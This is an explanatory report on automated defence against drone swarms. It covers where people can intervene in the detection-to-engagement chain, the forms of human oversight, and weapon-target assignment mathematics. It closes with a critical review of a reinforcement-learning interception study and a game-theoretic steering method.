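# Human oversight and incomplete information in automated defence against drone swarms

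## How counter-drone defence works and where a person can intervene

A counter-drone system, which military texts usually call a counter-unmanned aircraft system (C-UAS), is a set of sensors, software and weapons that detect, track, identify and stop hostile drones. Air forces have known for decades how to shoot down jets and missiles, but small drones are harder to stop. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, gives two main reasons. Drones are smaller and slower than the aircraft that engineers tuned most air-defence radars to detect, and they are cheap enough to send in large numbers.

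The number of drones in a swarm pushes armed forces towards automation. One officer can examine a single drone carefully, but can hardly do the same for forty that arrive within a few minutes. Software therefore takes over more of the work, and how much control people keep over what the weapons fire at remains an open question. That depends a good deal on the stage at which a person can intervene and what they know by then.

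### One drone, from first contact to damage assessment

The Shahed is an Iranian one-way attack drone that carries its warhead into the target. *Small Drones, Big Problems*, an Inside Unmanned Systems article about a handbook that the Pentagon's Joint Interagency Task Force 401 released in July 2026, says drones of this class fly at 70 to 140 miles per hour. At 110 miles per hour, a Shahed covers about three kilometres a minute. If an airbase's sensors first detect it 15 kilometres away, the defenders have about five minutes to complete all the remaining steps.

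Military writers divide those minutes in different ways. The US Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), a manual for brigades and smaller units, lists four steps: detect, identify, decide and defeat. The Army has since issued a May 2025 edition (Soldier Systems, *US Army Publishes ATP 3-01.81, Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Operations*). RUSI (2024), the British defence institute, treats detection, classification, discrimination and cueing as separate tasks. Dividing the process into seven steps makes it easier to see where a person can intervene.

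Sensors pick up radar echoes, radio signals, sound, heat or light and register a contact, which indicates only that something is there. Radar works in all weather, but it detects small, low, slow objects only at short range, and clutter produces false alarms. Radio receivers are cheap and hard for an enemy to find, but they are no use against Shahed drones. A Shahed communicates with its ground station only before launch, as Wouters (2026) explains in a policy brief for a Brussels research centre. Ukraine therefore listens for Shaheds with microphones on mobile-phone towers. Detection is automatic except in units without such equipment, where a soldier on air guard scans the sky by eye.

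Tracking joins successive contacts into a record of the object's position, heading and speed. Software nearly always does this, and it can also aim other sensors. For example, a microphone network with poor resolution may point a camera and a laser rangefinder at the right patch of sky.

At the classification step, the system uses the track, the pictures and any recorded signatures to label the object as a bird, a quadcopter or a fixed-wing drone, ideally with the exact model and payload. Some advanced systems use computer vision to compare data from several sensors and propose the label. Much of this depends on libraries of known signatures, so classification is less reliable for new or modified drones.

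A drone's model may not show whether it is hostile, because both sides may fly the same one, as they do with commercial drones in Ukraine. Many friendly drones also carry no electronic identification. The US Army distinguishes positive identification, which is based on observed characteristics of the aircraft, from procedural identification, which is based on who has permission to fly where, when and how high. The drone is then judged friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown. Software can apply the procedural rules very fast, but hostility still has to be inferred from sensor measurements of shape, speed and emissions, and from knowledge of everyone else's flight plans, which may be out of date.

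Allocation means deciding which effector (whatever stops the drone) engages which drone, and when. The decision depends on the hostile tracks, the weapons and ammunition available, the list of things to protect and the rules of engagement. In the Army's manual, this step begins with deciding whether to engage at all, a decision that is easy to overlook when software presents ready-made pairings of effectors and drones. The technical literature treats the pairing as an optimisation problem called weapon-target assignment.

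The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, an extract from a commercial handbook for soldiers, describes a last check before engagement. The crew confirms the target's classification and identification again, someone gives final approval under the law and the rules of engagement, and the weapon receives its order. After that, the weapon may guide itself. Wouters describes some interceptor drones that use an onboard chip to keep tracking the target's shape once a human operator has locked on, even if jamming has cut the radio link. Without that link, the operator cannot call the interceptor back.

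Damage assessment uses the sensor data available after a shot and leads to an all-clear, a second engagement or a warning to the threatened site. Software can report that a track has stopped, but the drone may have been destroyed or may have dropped behind a hill. Other weapons should keep tracking until somebody knows which.

Units vary widely in how much of this they automate. In the 2023 manual, a soldier who spots a drone may report it by radio, and the report passes from platoon to company to battalion to brigade, where the air-defence staff enter it into a computer. At the more automated end, Tom Konicki of the manufacturer Honeywell Aerospace told Military Times that operators of some systems watch six to eight screens at once, and that his company's software merges the feeds into one. Konicki was describing his own company's product, but the problem it addresses is plausible.

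### Effectors and their side effects

No single effector works against every drone. Pettyjohn and Campbell argue for layering different types so that they compensate for each other's weaknesses.

| Effector | How it stops the drone | Limits | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | Bullets or fragments | Short range, heavy use of ammunition | Stray rounds, debris |
| Rocket or missile | Blast, fragments or impact | Cost and small stocks | Debris |
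| Interceptor drone | Ramming or a small charge | Must outrun its target; fairly short range | Debris |
| Jammer or spoofer | Cuts the control link or corrupts satellite navigation | Radio jamming fails against drones that need no link | Interference with other users; drone may crash |
| High-energy laser | Burns the drone or blinds its camera | One target at a time; weather and dust weaken the beam | Debris |
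| High-power microwave | Disables electronics with a pulse | Range of a few kilometres | Damage to friendly electronics |

Shooting early means the wreckage falls on empty or enemy-held ground, which is partly why the US Army recommends early engagement, but it also leaves less time to identify the object. Nets can reduce falling debris but only work at close range. Jamming also carries a risk, because a drone that loses its signals can fall on whatever is underneath.

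Stray rounds matter most with the cheapest defences, such as small arms. With these, the Army relies on volume of fire. Everyone aims at a point in front of the drone and fires until it has flown past, and machine-gunners on vehicles fire bursts of 50 to 100 rounds at a drone coming straight at them. Most of those bullets miss and land elsewhere, so commanders following the Army's manual consider whether the area is urban or rural. Jamming can also disrupt friendly radios on the same band as the drone's control signal, which the Army calls "frequency fratricide".

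The most serious error is an attack on a friendly or civil aircraft. Letting junior units decide to fire speeds up the response but, as the Army's manual acknowledges, raises the risk that they shoot down one of their own drones. A crude way to protect civil aircraft is to keep them out of the airspace. During a Ukrainian attack in October 2026, Russian authorities restricted flights at three Moscow airports and in 18 other cities, and two aircraft from Istanbul turned back, according to Yeni Safak's *Russia says record 1,214 Ukrainian drones struck 20 regions overnight*.

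Before approving a shot, a person therefore needs to know whether the target is hostile, what lies under and behind it, who else is using the frequency, and what other aircraft are nearby. A display that shows a red symbol and a recommended weapon may indicate that the target is hostile but leave out the other information.

### Why numbers change the problem

A defender with a good sensor and a good weapon can fire at a single drone, check the result and fire again. But most weapons engage drones one at a time, so a large enough group will get some through. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laser needs eight seconds to disable each drone and two more to turn to the next, and that the drones cross its range in one minute. The laser can stop six. If ten arrive together, four get through even if it never misses, and a person or a machine has to choose which four. High-power microwaves are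 the exception, and Pettyjohn and Campbell think they may be the only technology able to disable large groups of small drones at once. However, microwave weapons have such a short range that they are a last line of defence, and if the pulse fails, there is no time to try anything else.

On 16 November 2026 the Russian military said that it had shot down 1,336 Ukrainian drones since the previous evening, the most since the full-scale invasion began in 2022. *Russia says it shot down record 1,336 Ukrainian drones in overnight attacks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Business Standard, adds that nobody could verify the figure independently and that official reports did not say how many drones reached their targets. In the same report, Thomas Withington, an air-defence analyst at RUSI, said that as a rule of thumb about 10 per cent get through. If that held that night and the Russian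 figure is right, roughly 150 drones got through.

Both conditions are very uncertain. Gulf states reported a similar proportion in the first 12 days of the 2026 war with Iran, when they faced more than 2,300 drones and 300 missiles and, by Wouters' account, intercepted around 90 per cent. But those figures also come from the defenders. The share that gets through also cannot always be 10 per cent, because in the laser example it rises as soon as the drones outnumber the available shots.

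The strain on a defence depends on how many drones are within reach of the same few weapons in the same few minutes, which national totals do not show. The 1,336 drones came over several hours, across an area from the Black Sea to Moscow, so no single battery faced them all.

The 2026 handbook separates "mass" swarms, in which many drones are launched together or in sequence at a common objective, from "intelligent" swarms, whose members adapt and divide tasks without constant human direction. Intelligent swarms are still mostly a prospect. Robert Tollast writes in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* that current technology is better described as one operator controlling many drones, and that swarming has not occurred on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. The distinction makes little difference to the defender's queue at first, since a hundred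 drones arriving together need a hundred decisions even if they are unintelligent. Coordination would make defence harder, because drones that react to it can make an allocation of weapons to targets obsolete while the weapons are still turning.

### Where each form of oversight puts the person

Under per-target approval, often called "human in the loop", the system may detect, track and classify targets, allocate weapons to them and recommend engagements, but a person must approve each engagement. If the operator is busy, unsure or cut off, the system does not fire. This protects an airliner that the system has mistaken for a threat, but it may also let a real attack on an airbase succeed. In an early statement of the American position, Colonel Marc Pelini of the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that existing policy required a human within the decision (ASDNews, *DOD Official Discusses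 Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI*, 2021). The article also acknowledges that a swarm may one day require faster decisions than a single human can make.

Under supervision with veto ("human on the loop"), the system proceeds from allocation to engagement by itself unless someone stops it. The operator may have the same screen and training as in a system that requires approval, but if the operator is busy, unsure or cut off, the weapon now fires instead of holding fire. How useful the veto is depends on the time between when the system displays a planned engagement and the last moment a stop command still works.

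With advance authorisation, a person decides before any drone is detected. A commander sets an area, a period and the types of target, and the system engages whatever fits. Armies have long given human gunners roughly similar orders. Under "weapons tight", US Army crews engage only drones that they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they engage any drone that they have not positively identified as friendly, including unknown ones. A gunner under "weapons free" can still hesitate if an unknown drone does not seem to be attacking. Unless an engineer has built a similar check into software that follows the same rule, the system will fire on a friendly drone that it has misclassified as unknown.

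The boundaries between these positions are less clear in real systems. An operator who locks an interceptor drone onto its target has approved that target, but the approval may be a minute old at impact. A microwave pulse reaches everything in its beam, so a single approval covers several drones and any friendly electronics among them. A commander can also use different forms of control in different sectors, such as requiring approval near an air corridor and authorising engagements in advance over open sea.

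### Knowledge, time and power

Many critics and governments want to judge such arrangements by whether they allow meaningful human control. The standard recognises that someone can be formally in charge of a weapon but have no real influence over it. It can be divided into three requirements, each of which applies at some point in the sequence.

The person needs to know the results of detection, tracking, classification and identification, and to have some sense of how reliable they are. The person also needs time to judge, which is the time between a usable identification and the last useful shot. In the Shahed example, if the defence takes four of its five minutes to establish what the object is, one minute remains for everything else. How much a person can do in that minute has to be measured, and it shrinks with every additional drone. The person also needs the power to stop the engagement,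 which requires three things: the authority to refuse, a working link, and a weapon that can still respond. An operator can switch off a laser while it is heating its target but cannot stop a bullet that has already been fired.

People disagree about what the standard requires. Some hold that a commander who understands the system and sets tight limits in advance has exercised control over every shot within them. Others want a separate human judgement for each engagement, which would rule out advance authorisation and perhaps the veto. There is also no agreement on how many seconds the operator must have to decide or how much they must know. The three requirements can also conflict, since a display that gives the operator more information takes longer to read.

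### When a decision aid becomes a weapon

A decision aid ranks targets and recommends effectors, but a person engages the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, though legal definitions vary in their details. The Pentagon's 2026 handbook treats artificial intelligence as a decision aid. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, artificial intelligence sorts and correlates sensor data and flags anomalies, and it "does not counter drones. People do." A notice in Small Wars Journal (2026) likewise describes the tools in the handbook's chapter as relieving overload while leaving human judgement in place. According to the handbook, autonomy is expected to have wider latitude in combat than in defence of the homeland.

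A system that recommends targets to a person and one that fires automatically can be almost the same in engineering terms. The ranked list of targets shown on the operator's screen could be sent straight to the launcher instead, removing only the step where a person approves the shot. Requiring approval improves the outcome only if the person rejects recommendations more often when they are wrong.

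An operator might face thirty tracks that the software has labelled hostile, each already paired with a weapon. The first several recommendations are right. Unless the designers kept disagreements between sensors visible, the merged display shows only the system's conclusion, and the operator has nothing to check it against. The operator must explain a refusal afterwards but can approve with a tap. Even an operator with little automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, could reasonably approve everything on that screen. Someone then adds a button that approves the whole list. The system is still documented as a decision aid, but the weapon now engages the same targets it would have engaged without an operator, a few seconds later.

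Approval logs alone are not enough to tell whether an operator is rubber-stamping the system's recommendations. An operator who approves 99 out of 100 may be checking each one carefully, if the system is right 99 times in 100. To find out, an exercise has to include some wrong recommendations, such as a friendly drone labelled hostile, and count how many the operator catches in the time a real attack would allow.

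## Assigning weapons to targets as a mathematical problem

Software that recommends which effector should engage which drone needs to compare different sets of pairings. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to the use of scarce resources, have worked on this problem since Alan Manne published an article on target assignment in 1958. Most of their work concerns missiles, but the same mathematics applies to drones.

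### The static problem

In the static problem the defender knows every incoming drone, fires once and does not wait to see the result. Kline (2018), in *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments*, a dissertation at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, sets out Manne's version. The defender chooses whole numbers $x_{ij}$ to minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j \prod_{i=1}^{m} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

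Here $j$ numbers the $n$ drones and $i$ numbers the $m$ types of weapon. The value $v_j$ is the loss that drone $j$ will cause if it gets through. One shot from weapon type $i$ destroys drone $j$ with probability $p_{ij}$, so the drone survives that shot with probability $1-p_{ij}$. The defender fires $x_{ij}$ such shots. Multiplying the survival probabilities for every shot fired at a drone gives its chance of surviving them all, and multiplying that by $v_j$ gives the expected loss from that drone. The sum is the total expected loss from all the drones. The defender cannot fire more weapons of any type than it has in stock.

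Suppose a defender has two interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of hitting. Drone A threatens a loss of 10 and drone B a loss of 4, in whatever unit the defender uses. Firing one interceptor at each drone gives an expected loss of 10 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.3 = 4.2. Firing both at A gives 10 × 0.09 + 4 = 4.9, so it is better to split them. A second interceptor fired at A would reduce the expected loss by only 2.1, because the first has probably destroyed the drone, while firing it at B reduces the loss by 2.8. If the defender put the loss from B at less than 3, it would be better to fire both at A.

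The multiplication is correct only if the shots miss independently. In that case, two interceptors leave A a 0.09 chance of survival. If both follow the same radar track, a fault in it can make both miss, and A's chance of survival can be as high as 0.3.

The sum also doesn't penalise the use of ammunition, so any shot with some chance of hitting improves the result, and the best plan fires everything in stock. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for each weapon used. Its method is for launchers that have no central command node and each see only some of the targets. Other versions that Kline collects assign values to the protected assets instead of the drones. These need the probability that a given drone will destroy a given asset, which means estimating where each drone is heading.

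### How hard it is to solve

If all weapons are equally effective against any given drone, a greedy rule finds the best assignment. The rule assigns each weapon in turn to the drone where it reduces the expected loss most.

When the weapons differ, the greedy rule can do much worse than the best assignment. Suppose, again with invented figures, that drone A threatens a loss of 10 and drone B a loss of 9. A laser has a 0.9 chance of stopping A and a 0.8 chance of stopping B, while a gun has a 0.8 chance against A but only 0.1 against B. The greedy rule assigns the laser to A, because that single pairing reduces the expected loss most, and leaves the gun for B. The total expected loss is then 9.1. Swapping the two weapons reduces it to 3.8.

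Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the general problem is NP-complete. This means that no known method is guaranteed to run in a manageable time as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) describes the 1986 result more cautiously, as showing that the problem is "at least weakly" NP-complete. It also proves that if the number of targets stays fixed, an efficient method can get as close to the optimum as the user likes. This helps less against a swarm, because the attacker increases the number of targets.

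Checking every possible assignment soon takes too long. Nine weapons and eight targets allow 8⁹ assignments, about 134 million. Kline reports that Johansson and Falkman needed 13 minutes to check them all in 2009, and almost 44 minutes when they added a ninth target. The airbase in the Shahed example has about five minutes for its entire response.

Better exact methods avoid checking most assignments individually. Branch and bound divides the possible assignments into groups, calculates the lowest loss that any assignment in a group could achieve, and discards the group if that loss is worse than that of an assignment already found. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003) used this approach in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* to solve a case with 80 weapons and 80 targets exactly, which took their desktop computer about 16 hours.

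Their approximate method was far faster. It first builds a reasonable assignment, then looks for ways to improve it by having several weapons trade targets in a ring. The largest test, with 200 weapons and 400 targets, took under three seconds, and every result in the tests was within about 0.006 per cent of the optimum. The team concluded that assigning weapons to targets was now a "well-solved problem".

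Kline's branch-and-bound program, which looked for exact solutions, could not finish within seven days on anything larger than ten weapons and ten targets. He also found that in roughly 21 per cent of cases, a commercial solver working on Manne's original formula wrongly reported that it had found the optimum. Rewriting the formula with logarithms made the solver more reliable.

*Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) has since reported exact solutions in seconds for problems that used to take hours. Its method handles up to 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) instead replaces the original problem with a much larger linear one and controls the approximation error.

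Computing time is therefore no longer a good reason to doubt automated allocation, at least for the static problem, but uncertainty about the inputs is a better one. Ahuja and colleagues drew target values at random between 25 and 100 and hit probabilities between 0.60 and 0.90, because the real data are classified. Their tests measured how quickly and how well the methods solve the formula. A faster solver can't establish whether a particular gun really has a 0.7 chance of hitting a particular drone on a foggy night.

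### Firing, looking and firing again

The dynamic problem adds time, and Kline distinguishes two main versions of it. In shoot-look-shoot, the defender fires, observes which targets survived and fires at those again. In the two-stage problem, a second wave follows the first, and the defender knows only how likely that wave is to be large or small, so may have to keep some interceptors in reserve.

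Seeing the result of one shot before firing the next can greatly reduce the expected loss. Suppose the defender in the earlier example has time to fire one interceptor, see the result and then fire the other with the same chance of a hit. The best plan is to fire at A first. If the first interceptor hits (probability 0.7), the second goes to B and the expected loss is 1.2. If it misses (probability 0.3), the second also goes to A and the expected loss is 7. The average is 2.94, compared with 4.2 when the defender fires both at once.

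With two interceptors, this is easy to work out backwards from the last shot. With 50 drones, a single round can leave 2⁵⁰ possible sets of survivors, roughly a quadrillion, so researchers approximate. For example, Ahner and Parson's method, which Kline builds on, simulates many possible second waves to estimate what each interceptor held in reserve would be worth, then compares that with what it could achieve in the first wave.

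More realistic models also include the earliest and latest time each weapon can fire at each target, or the number of interceptors that the available guidance equipment can steer at once. Khosla, who proposed a model with this guidance limit in 2001, warned that the search was huge even for a modest number of threats.

*Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026) revises the allocation after each round according to which threats remain. Its literature review notes that the classical papers mostly plan a single round or fix the whole plan beforehand. Revising the allocation after each round depends on the defender correctly observing which threats have survived, which researchers have long known is difficult. *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* (2026) cites a 1997 article in which Kress and a co-author evaluated shoot-look-shoot tactics with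 incomplete damage information.

### Deciding without knowing the true state

The standard framework for decisions of this kind is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has these parts:

- a set of possible states, such as which drones are still flying, where they are heading and which of them are hostile
- a set of actions, such as firing a given effector at a given drone, or waiting
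- the probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$
- the probabilities $O(o \mid s', a)$ that the sensors then report observation $o$
- a cost or reward for each state and action.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means that the defender sees only the reports, not the state itself.

The defender can still keep track of how probable each state is. This list of probabilities is the belief state, written $b$. After each action and report, the defender updates it with Bayes' rule:

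$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum predicts how likely each state is after the action, before any report arrives. The factor in front increases the probability of states in which the report received was likely. The symbol ∝ means the results still need to be scaled to add up to one.

In the example, the chance that A has survived the first interceptor is 0.3 before any report. Suppose the sensors report a kill 90 per cent of the time when the drone is destroyed and 20 per cent of the time when it has survived. A reported kill lowers the chance that A is still flying to about 0.09, and a reported miss raises it to about 0.77. The defender should still send the second interceptor to B after a reported kill and to A after a reported miss. The expected loss is now 3.39, which is 0.45 higher than with a perfect report but still much lower than with no report.

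The belief state contains everything in the history of reports that matters for the next decision. An exact solution would therefore give the best action for every possible belief. Finding one takes a few lines of arithmetic for two drones and one report, but is infeasible for a swarm. If each of 50 drones may be flying or destroyed, and hostile or friendly, there are 4⁵⁰ states, about 10³⁰, and a full belief state needs a probability for each.

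The drones are seldom independent of each other, because one error in the signature library can mislabel a whole formation. If they were independent, 50 short lists would be enough. Planning ahead would remain a problem even with a compact belief state, because every possible action leads to many possible reports, each of which calls for a different next action.

*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) models the defence against a swarm as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) with 50 drones and four effectors. At each step the defender picks one drone for each effector, which gives 50⁴, or 6.25 million, combinations. Two steps allow about 39 trillion sequences, not counting the different reports that might arrive between them. The sensors give noisy positions and uncertain estimates of each drone's size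 and explosive power. The defender cannot observe the rules that determine which zone each drone will attack.

Palmas trains a policy by reinforcement learning rather than trying to solve this exactly. In place of a belief state, he gives the policy the drones' recent and current positions, which indicate their direction of movement. This is a sensible shortcut, but it does not guarantee that the policy is close to the best one. It also does not produce an explicit probability that an operator could check, such as a 30 per cent chance that a particular drone is friendly. Every drone in Palmas's simulation is hostile, so that probability would always be zero there.

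### When one of the drones may be friendly

This version of the two-interceptor example has no second look. There is a 0.3 chance that B is friendly, and hitting a friendly drone causes a loss of 20. A friendly drone that the defender leaves alone causes no loss.

With one interceptor on each drone, A still contributes 3 to the expected loss. B contributes 0.7 × 4 × 0.3 = 0.84 from the chance that it is hostile and survives, and 0.3 × 0.7 × 20 = 4.2 from the chance that it is friendly and the interceptor hits it. The total is 8.04. Putting both interceptors on A gives an expected loss of 0.9 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.7, so this is now much the better plan, although it was the worse one when B was certainly hostile.

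The penalty for hitting a friend explains only part of this change. A 0.3 chance that B is friendly also lowers the threat it poses, by just enough to change the answer even without the penalty. The penalty makes more difference when that chance is smaller.

| Chance that B is friendly | Cost of hitting a friend | Expected loss, one on each | Expected loss, both on A | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
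| 0 | any | 4.20 | 4.90 | One on each |
| 0.3 | 0 | 3.84 | 3.70 | Both on A |
| 0.3 | 20 | 8.04 | 3.70 | Both on A |
| 0.1 | 5 | 4.43 | 4.50 | One on each |
| 0.1 | 20 | 5.48 | 4.50 | Both on A |

The drones, interceptors and sensor evidence are the same in the last two rows, but a defender who sets the friendly-fire penalty at 5 fires at B, while one who sets it at 20 does not. With no penalty, the defender should leave B alone only if the chance that it is friendly exceeds one in four. With a penalty of 20, a chance of about one in 24 is enough.

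The same arithmetic gives the value of identifying B before firing. If someone could establish immediately and with certainty whether B is hostile, the expected loss would fall from 3.7 to 3.21, because the defender would split the interceptors if B is hostile and send both to A if it is friendly. But if the check took so long that each interceptor's chance of a hit fell from 0.7 to 0.65, the expected loss would be 3.80, slightly worse than firing both at A immediately. Whether a human check is worth making therefore depends on how long it takes and how much the defender minds hitting a friend.

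An assignment is optimal only for a particular objective. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* examines how the preferred allocation rule changes across three operational objectives. One older formulation in Kline's survey treats all targets as equally important and maximises the chance of destroying all of them. With two interceptors and two hostile drones, A and B, that objective always assigns one interceptor to each drone, even if A threatens a loss of 10 and B a loss of 1, whereas Manne's formula would send both interceptors to A.

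Engineers can estimate hit probabilities from firing trials and identification errors from tests with known aircraft, but no trial can establish how many damaged hangars are as bad as one friendly aircraft shot down. Somebody has to decide that, usually long before the attack, and the operator who later sees the recommended pairings may not know what the decision was. Leaving friendly losses out of the calculation is also a decision, because it gives them no weight. Palmas's reward function subtracts points only when a drone hits a protected zone, so if someone used it unchanged where friendly drones also fly, it would subtract nothing for shooting one down.

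## Simulations in which every drone is detected

Palmas's policy is a neural network that learns only from damage to the protected zones. At each step of a simulated attack, it takes in the sensor data and assigns each effector a probability of choosing each drone. The software draws a target from those probabilities, the effector fires, and this continues until no drone is left in the air. Training then raises the probability of choices that led to less damage than expected and lowers the probability of the others. Palmas uses proximal policy optimisation, a common training method that limits how far each update can change the policy, so that one unlucky batch of attacks does not erase what the policy has learned.

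### Fifty drones against four guns

In the simulation, 50 drones attack three protected zones of different value, and four gun-like effectors defend them. Each drone has a top speed of 10, 20 or 30 metres a second and follows a path with random bends. The effectors turn at up to 90 degrees a second horizontally and 60 vertically, and need half a second between shots. A shot is more likely to destroy a drone the closer it passes.

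The sensors report every drone at every step, but with errors. Position errors are three times as large for small drones as for large ones. The sensors get a drone's size right 80 per cent of the time, but are less reliable about its explosive power. On average, five of the 50 drones carry a high-power charge. With the error rates that Palmas assumes, the sensors label about 11 drones as high-power, but only three or four of those are.

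Palmas tested the trained policy on 500 random attacks. Average damage was 40.70 per cent, compared with 52.14 per cent for a rule he wrote by hand, a reduction of 22 per cent. His project page gives results from the first version of the study, 41.30 against 50.34 per cent, a reduction of 18 per cent. The trained policy's advantage seems robust, though the size of that advantage is less so. Damage of around 40 per cent is still high, mostly because Palmas chose to set four guns against 50 drones.

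The 500 attacks vary the drones' starting points, types, destinations and paths, but the zones and guns stay where they were during training. Palmas writes that the policy adapts to new layouts without retraining, which these simulations do not test. A policy can learn the peculiarities of one site, such as which gun covers which approach, whereas the hand-written rule cannot.

### The rule that the policy beat

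The hand-written rule gives each drone $i$ a score and engages the drones with the lowest scores:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{e_i}\sum_{j} \frac{d_{ij}}{v_j r_j}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance from drone $i$ to zone $j$, $v_j$ is the zone's value and $r_j$ its radius. The explosive power $e_i$ is 1, 2 or 3. The rule adds a large number to the score of any drone that is already down, which puts that drone at the bottom of the list. According to the project page, the rule also keeps the guns from all engaging the same drone.

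The formula has no term for speed. If one drone is 600 metres from a zone and flying at 10 metres a second, and an otherwise identical drone is 1,200 metres away and flying at 30, the guns engage the nearer one first, although the other will arrive 20 seconds sooner. The formula has no term for heading either, so a drone flying past a zone gets the same score as one diving at it from the same spot. It also leaves out where the guns are pointing. A gun that has to turn halfway round loses two seconds, in which it could have fired about four shots at a drone already in front of it.

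The formula also seems to use the zones' values wrongly. It divides the distance to each zone by that zone's value, $v_j$, and adds up the results, which gives priority to drones near the less valuable zones. The division seems intended to do the opposite. Take two zones of equal radius, three kilometres apart, with values of 3 and 1. A drone directly above the more valuable zone scores 0/3 + 3/1 = 3. An identical drone above the less valuable zone scores 3/3 + 0/1 = 1, so the rule engages it first. The effect is small while the drones are far away, because all the distances are then similar, but it grows as they approach. Palmas observes that the learned policy protected the high-value zone better than the rule did, as one would expect if the released code follows the printed formula. Correcting the rule and running the 500 attacks again would show how much of the gain remains.

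Two other measurements suggest that where the guns are pointing also matters. Under the learned policy, the guns tracked targets 66.81 per cent of the time, against 53.29 per cent under the rule, and weapon utilisation was 63.29 per cent, against 54.99 per cent. Palmas found only a weak correlation between these measures and damage across attacks, so they probably don't explain the whole gain. Still, a rule that used arrival times and favoured drones near each gun's line of fire would be a stronger baseline, and it would take only a few more lines of code. One of the fast solvers for the static assignment problem would also be a stronger baseline.

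The learned policy may also have had less information than the rule. Palmas's paper describes inputs that include the drones' positions and classes and the state of the effectors. But in the diagram on his project page, the network has 150 inputs, one for the distance between each drone and each zone. If the diagram is complete, that version of the policy beat the rule without receiving the drones' explosive power or the direction of the guns, which would be stronger evidence of a weak rule than of a good policy.

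### Who is already down, and who approves the shot

Palmas trained the policy with invalid actions masked, so the software sets the probability of choosing a drone to zero once that drone has been destroyed or has hit something. The policy learned about ten times faster with masking than without it. Masking is a standard technique, and *Reinforcement Learning-Based Method for Collaborative Target Assignment Against Heterogeneous UAV Swarms*, from the Beijing Institute of Technology, also combines it with proximal policy optimisation. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) shows that masking is mathematically sound and that, when there are many invalid actions, it works much better than the usual alternative of subtracting points for them.

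The rules of a computer game determine exactly which moves are invalid, but an air-defence system has to work out from its sensors which drones are down. If the sensors wrongly report a kill, the mask removes a live drone from the list, and the policy cannot choose it however close it comes. If they miss a kill, the guns may keep firing at a disabled drone. Late reports also waste ammunition. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* counts an effector as wasted if it was assigned to a threat beyond the number it took to stop that threat. If three interceptors launch together and the first destroys the drone, the other two are wasted, even if the damage report is accurate.

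The hand-written rule receives the same perfect information about which drones are down, so the mask probably does not explain the gap between the rule and the learned policy. But perfect information probably makes both damage figures lower than they would be with real sensors. The 2020 study found that a policy trained with a mask still behaved usefully without it, which is mildly reassuring, although an incorrect mask is a different problem from a missing one.

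In Palmas's simulation, each drone keeps to its path whatever the guns do, and the policy is tested against the same kind of random attack it was trained on. He leaves decoys, stealth drones and coordinated groups to future work. The simulation also has no friendly or civil aircraft, so holding fire never protects anyone. The project page says the policy chooses which drone to target, "if any", but the network in the diagram has 200 outputs, 50 for each gun and none for "no target", so it has no direct way to decide against firing.

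In the paper's simulation, every drone always appears in the sensor picture. The paper calls this setting partially observable, which is technically correct, but its future work includes testing the policy under partial observability, with sensor noise and gaps in detection.

Palmas also describes the policy as a decision-support tool, with a human in the loop who approves or changes its recommendations in real time. But the simulation includes no human. The network's choices go straight to the guns, so the 40.70 per cent figure is for a fully autonomous defence. A person who approved each shot would add delay and might refuse some good recommendations along with some bad ones, but the study gives no way to estimate how this would affect damage.

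The project page proposes showing operators the policy's scores as a "threat level", but each score measures how likely a gun is to choose a drone. That probability can depend on what the other guns are likely to do, so a dangerous drone may get a low score from one gun because another gun usually deals with it. An operator who read that score as a threat level would conclude that the drone was harmless. The page also calls the system "both performant and safe", but the study did not test safety.

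### Steering interceptors as a game

Palmas's guns do not move. When the effectors are interceptor drones, allocation is harder to separate from steering, because the best target for an interceptor depends on where it can get to in time. Allen (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense*, a report from the American research centre MIT Lincoln Laboratory, treats allocation and steering together as a differential game. In such a game, the players steer continuously, and equations of motion limit how fast they can move and turn. One player is a team of guard drones and the other is a team of intruders, which Allen calls bandits.

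The method looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies $\gamma_G^*$ for the guards and $\gamma_B^*$ for the bandits such that neither team can do better by changing its own:

$$J_G(\gamma_G^*,\gamma_B^*) \le J_G(\gamma_G,\gamma_B^*), \qquad J_B(\gamma_G^*,\gamma_B^*) \le J_B(\gamma_G^*,\gamma_B)$$

$J_G$ is the guards' cost function and $J_B$ is the intruders'. $J_G$ is low if the guards finish the approach close to an intruder and with little turning left to do, and $J_B$ is low if the opposite happens. Each team's sharp turns also increase its own cost function.

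The full game is too complicated to solve directly, so the software works with an approximation and keeps updating it:

1. A central planner gives each guard a provisional target.
2. The software projects everyone's path, with the guards steering at their targets and the intruders flying straight.
3. Near those paths, it replaces the equations with simpler ones that it can solve for an equilibrium.
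4. The guards follow the first part of the resulting plan, and then the software starts again from the new positions.

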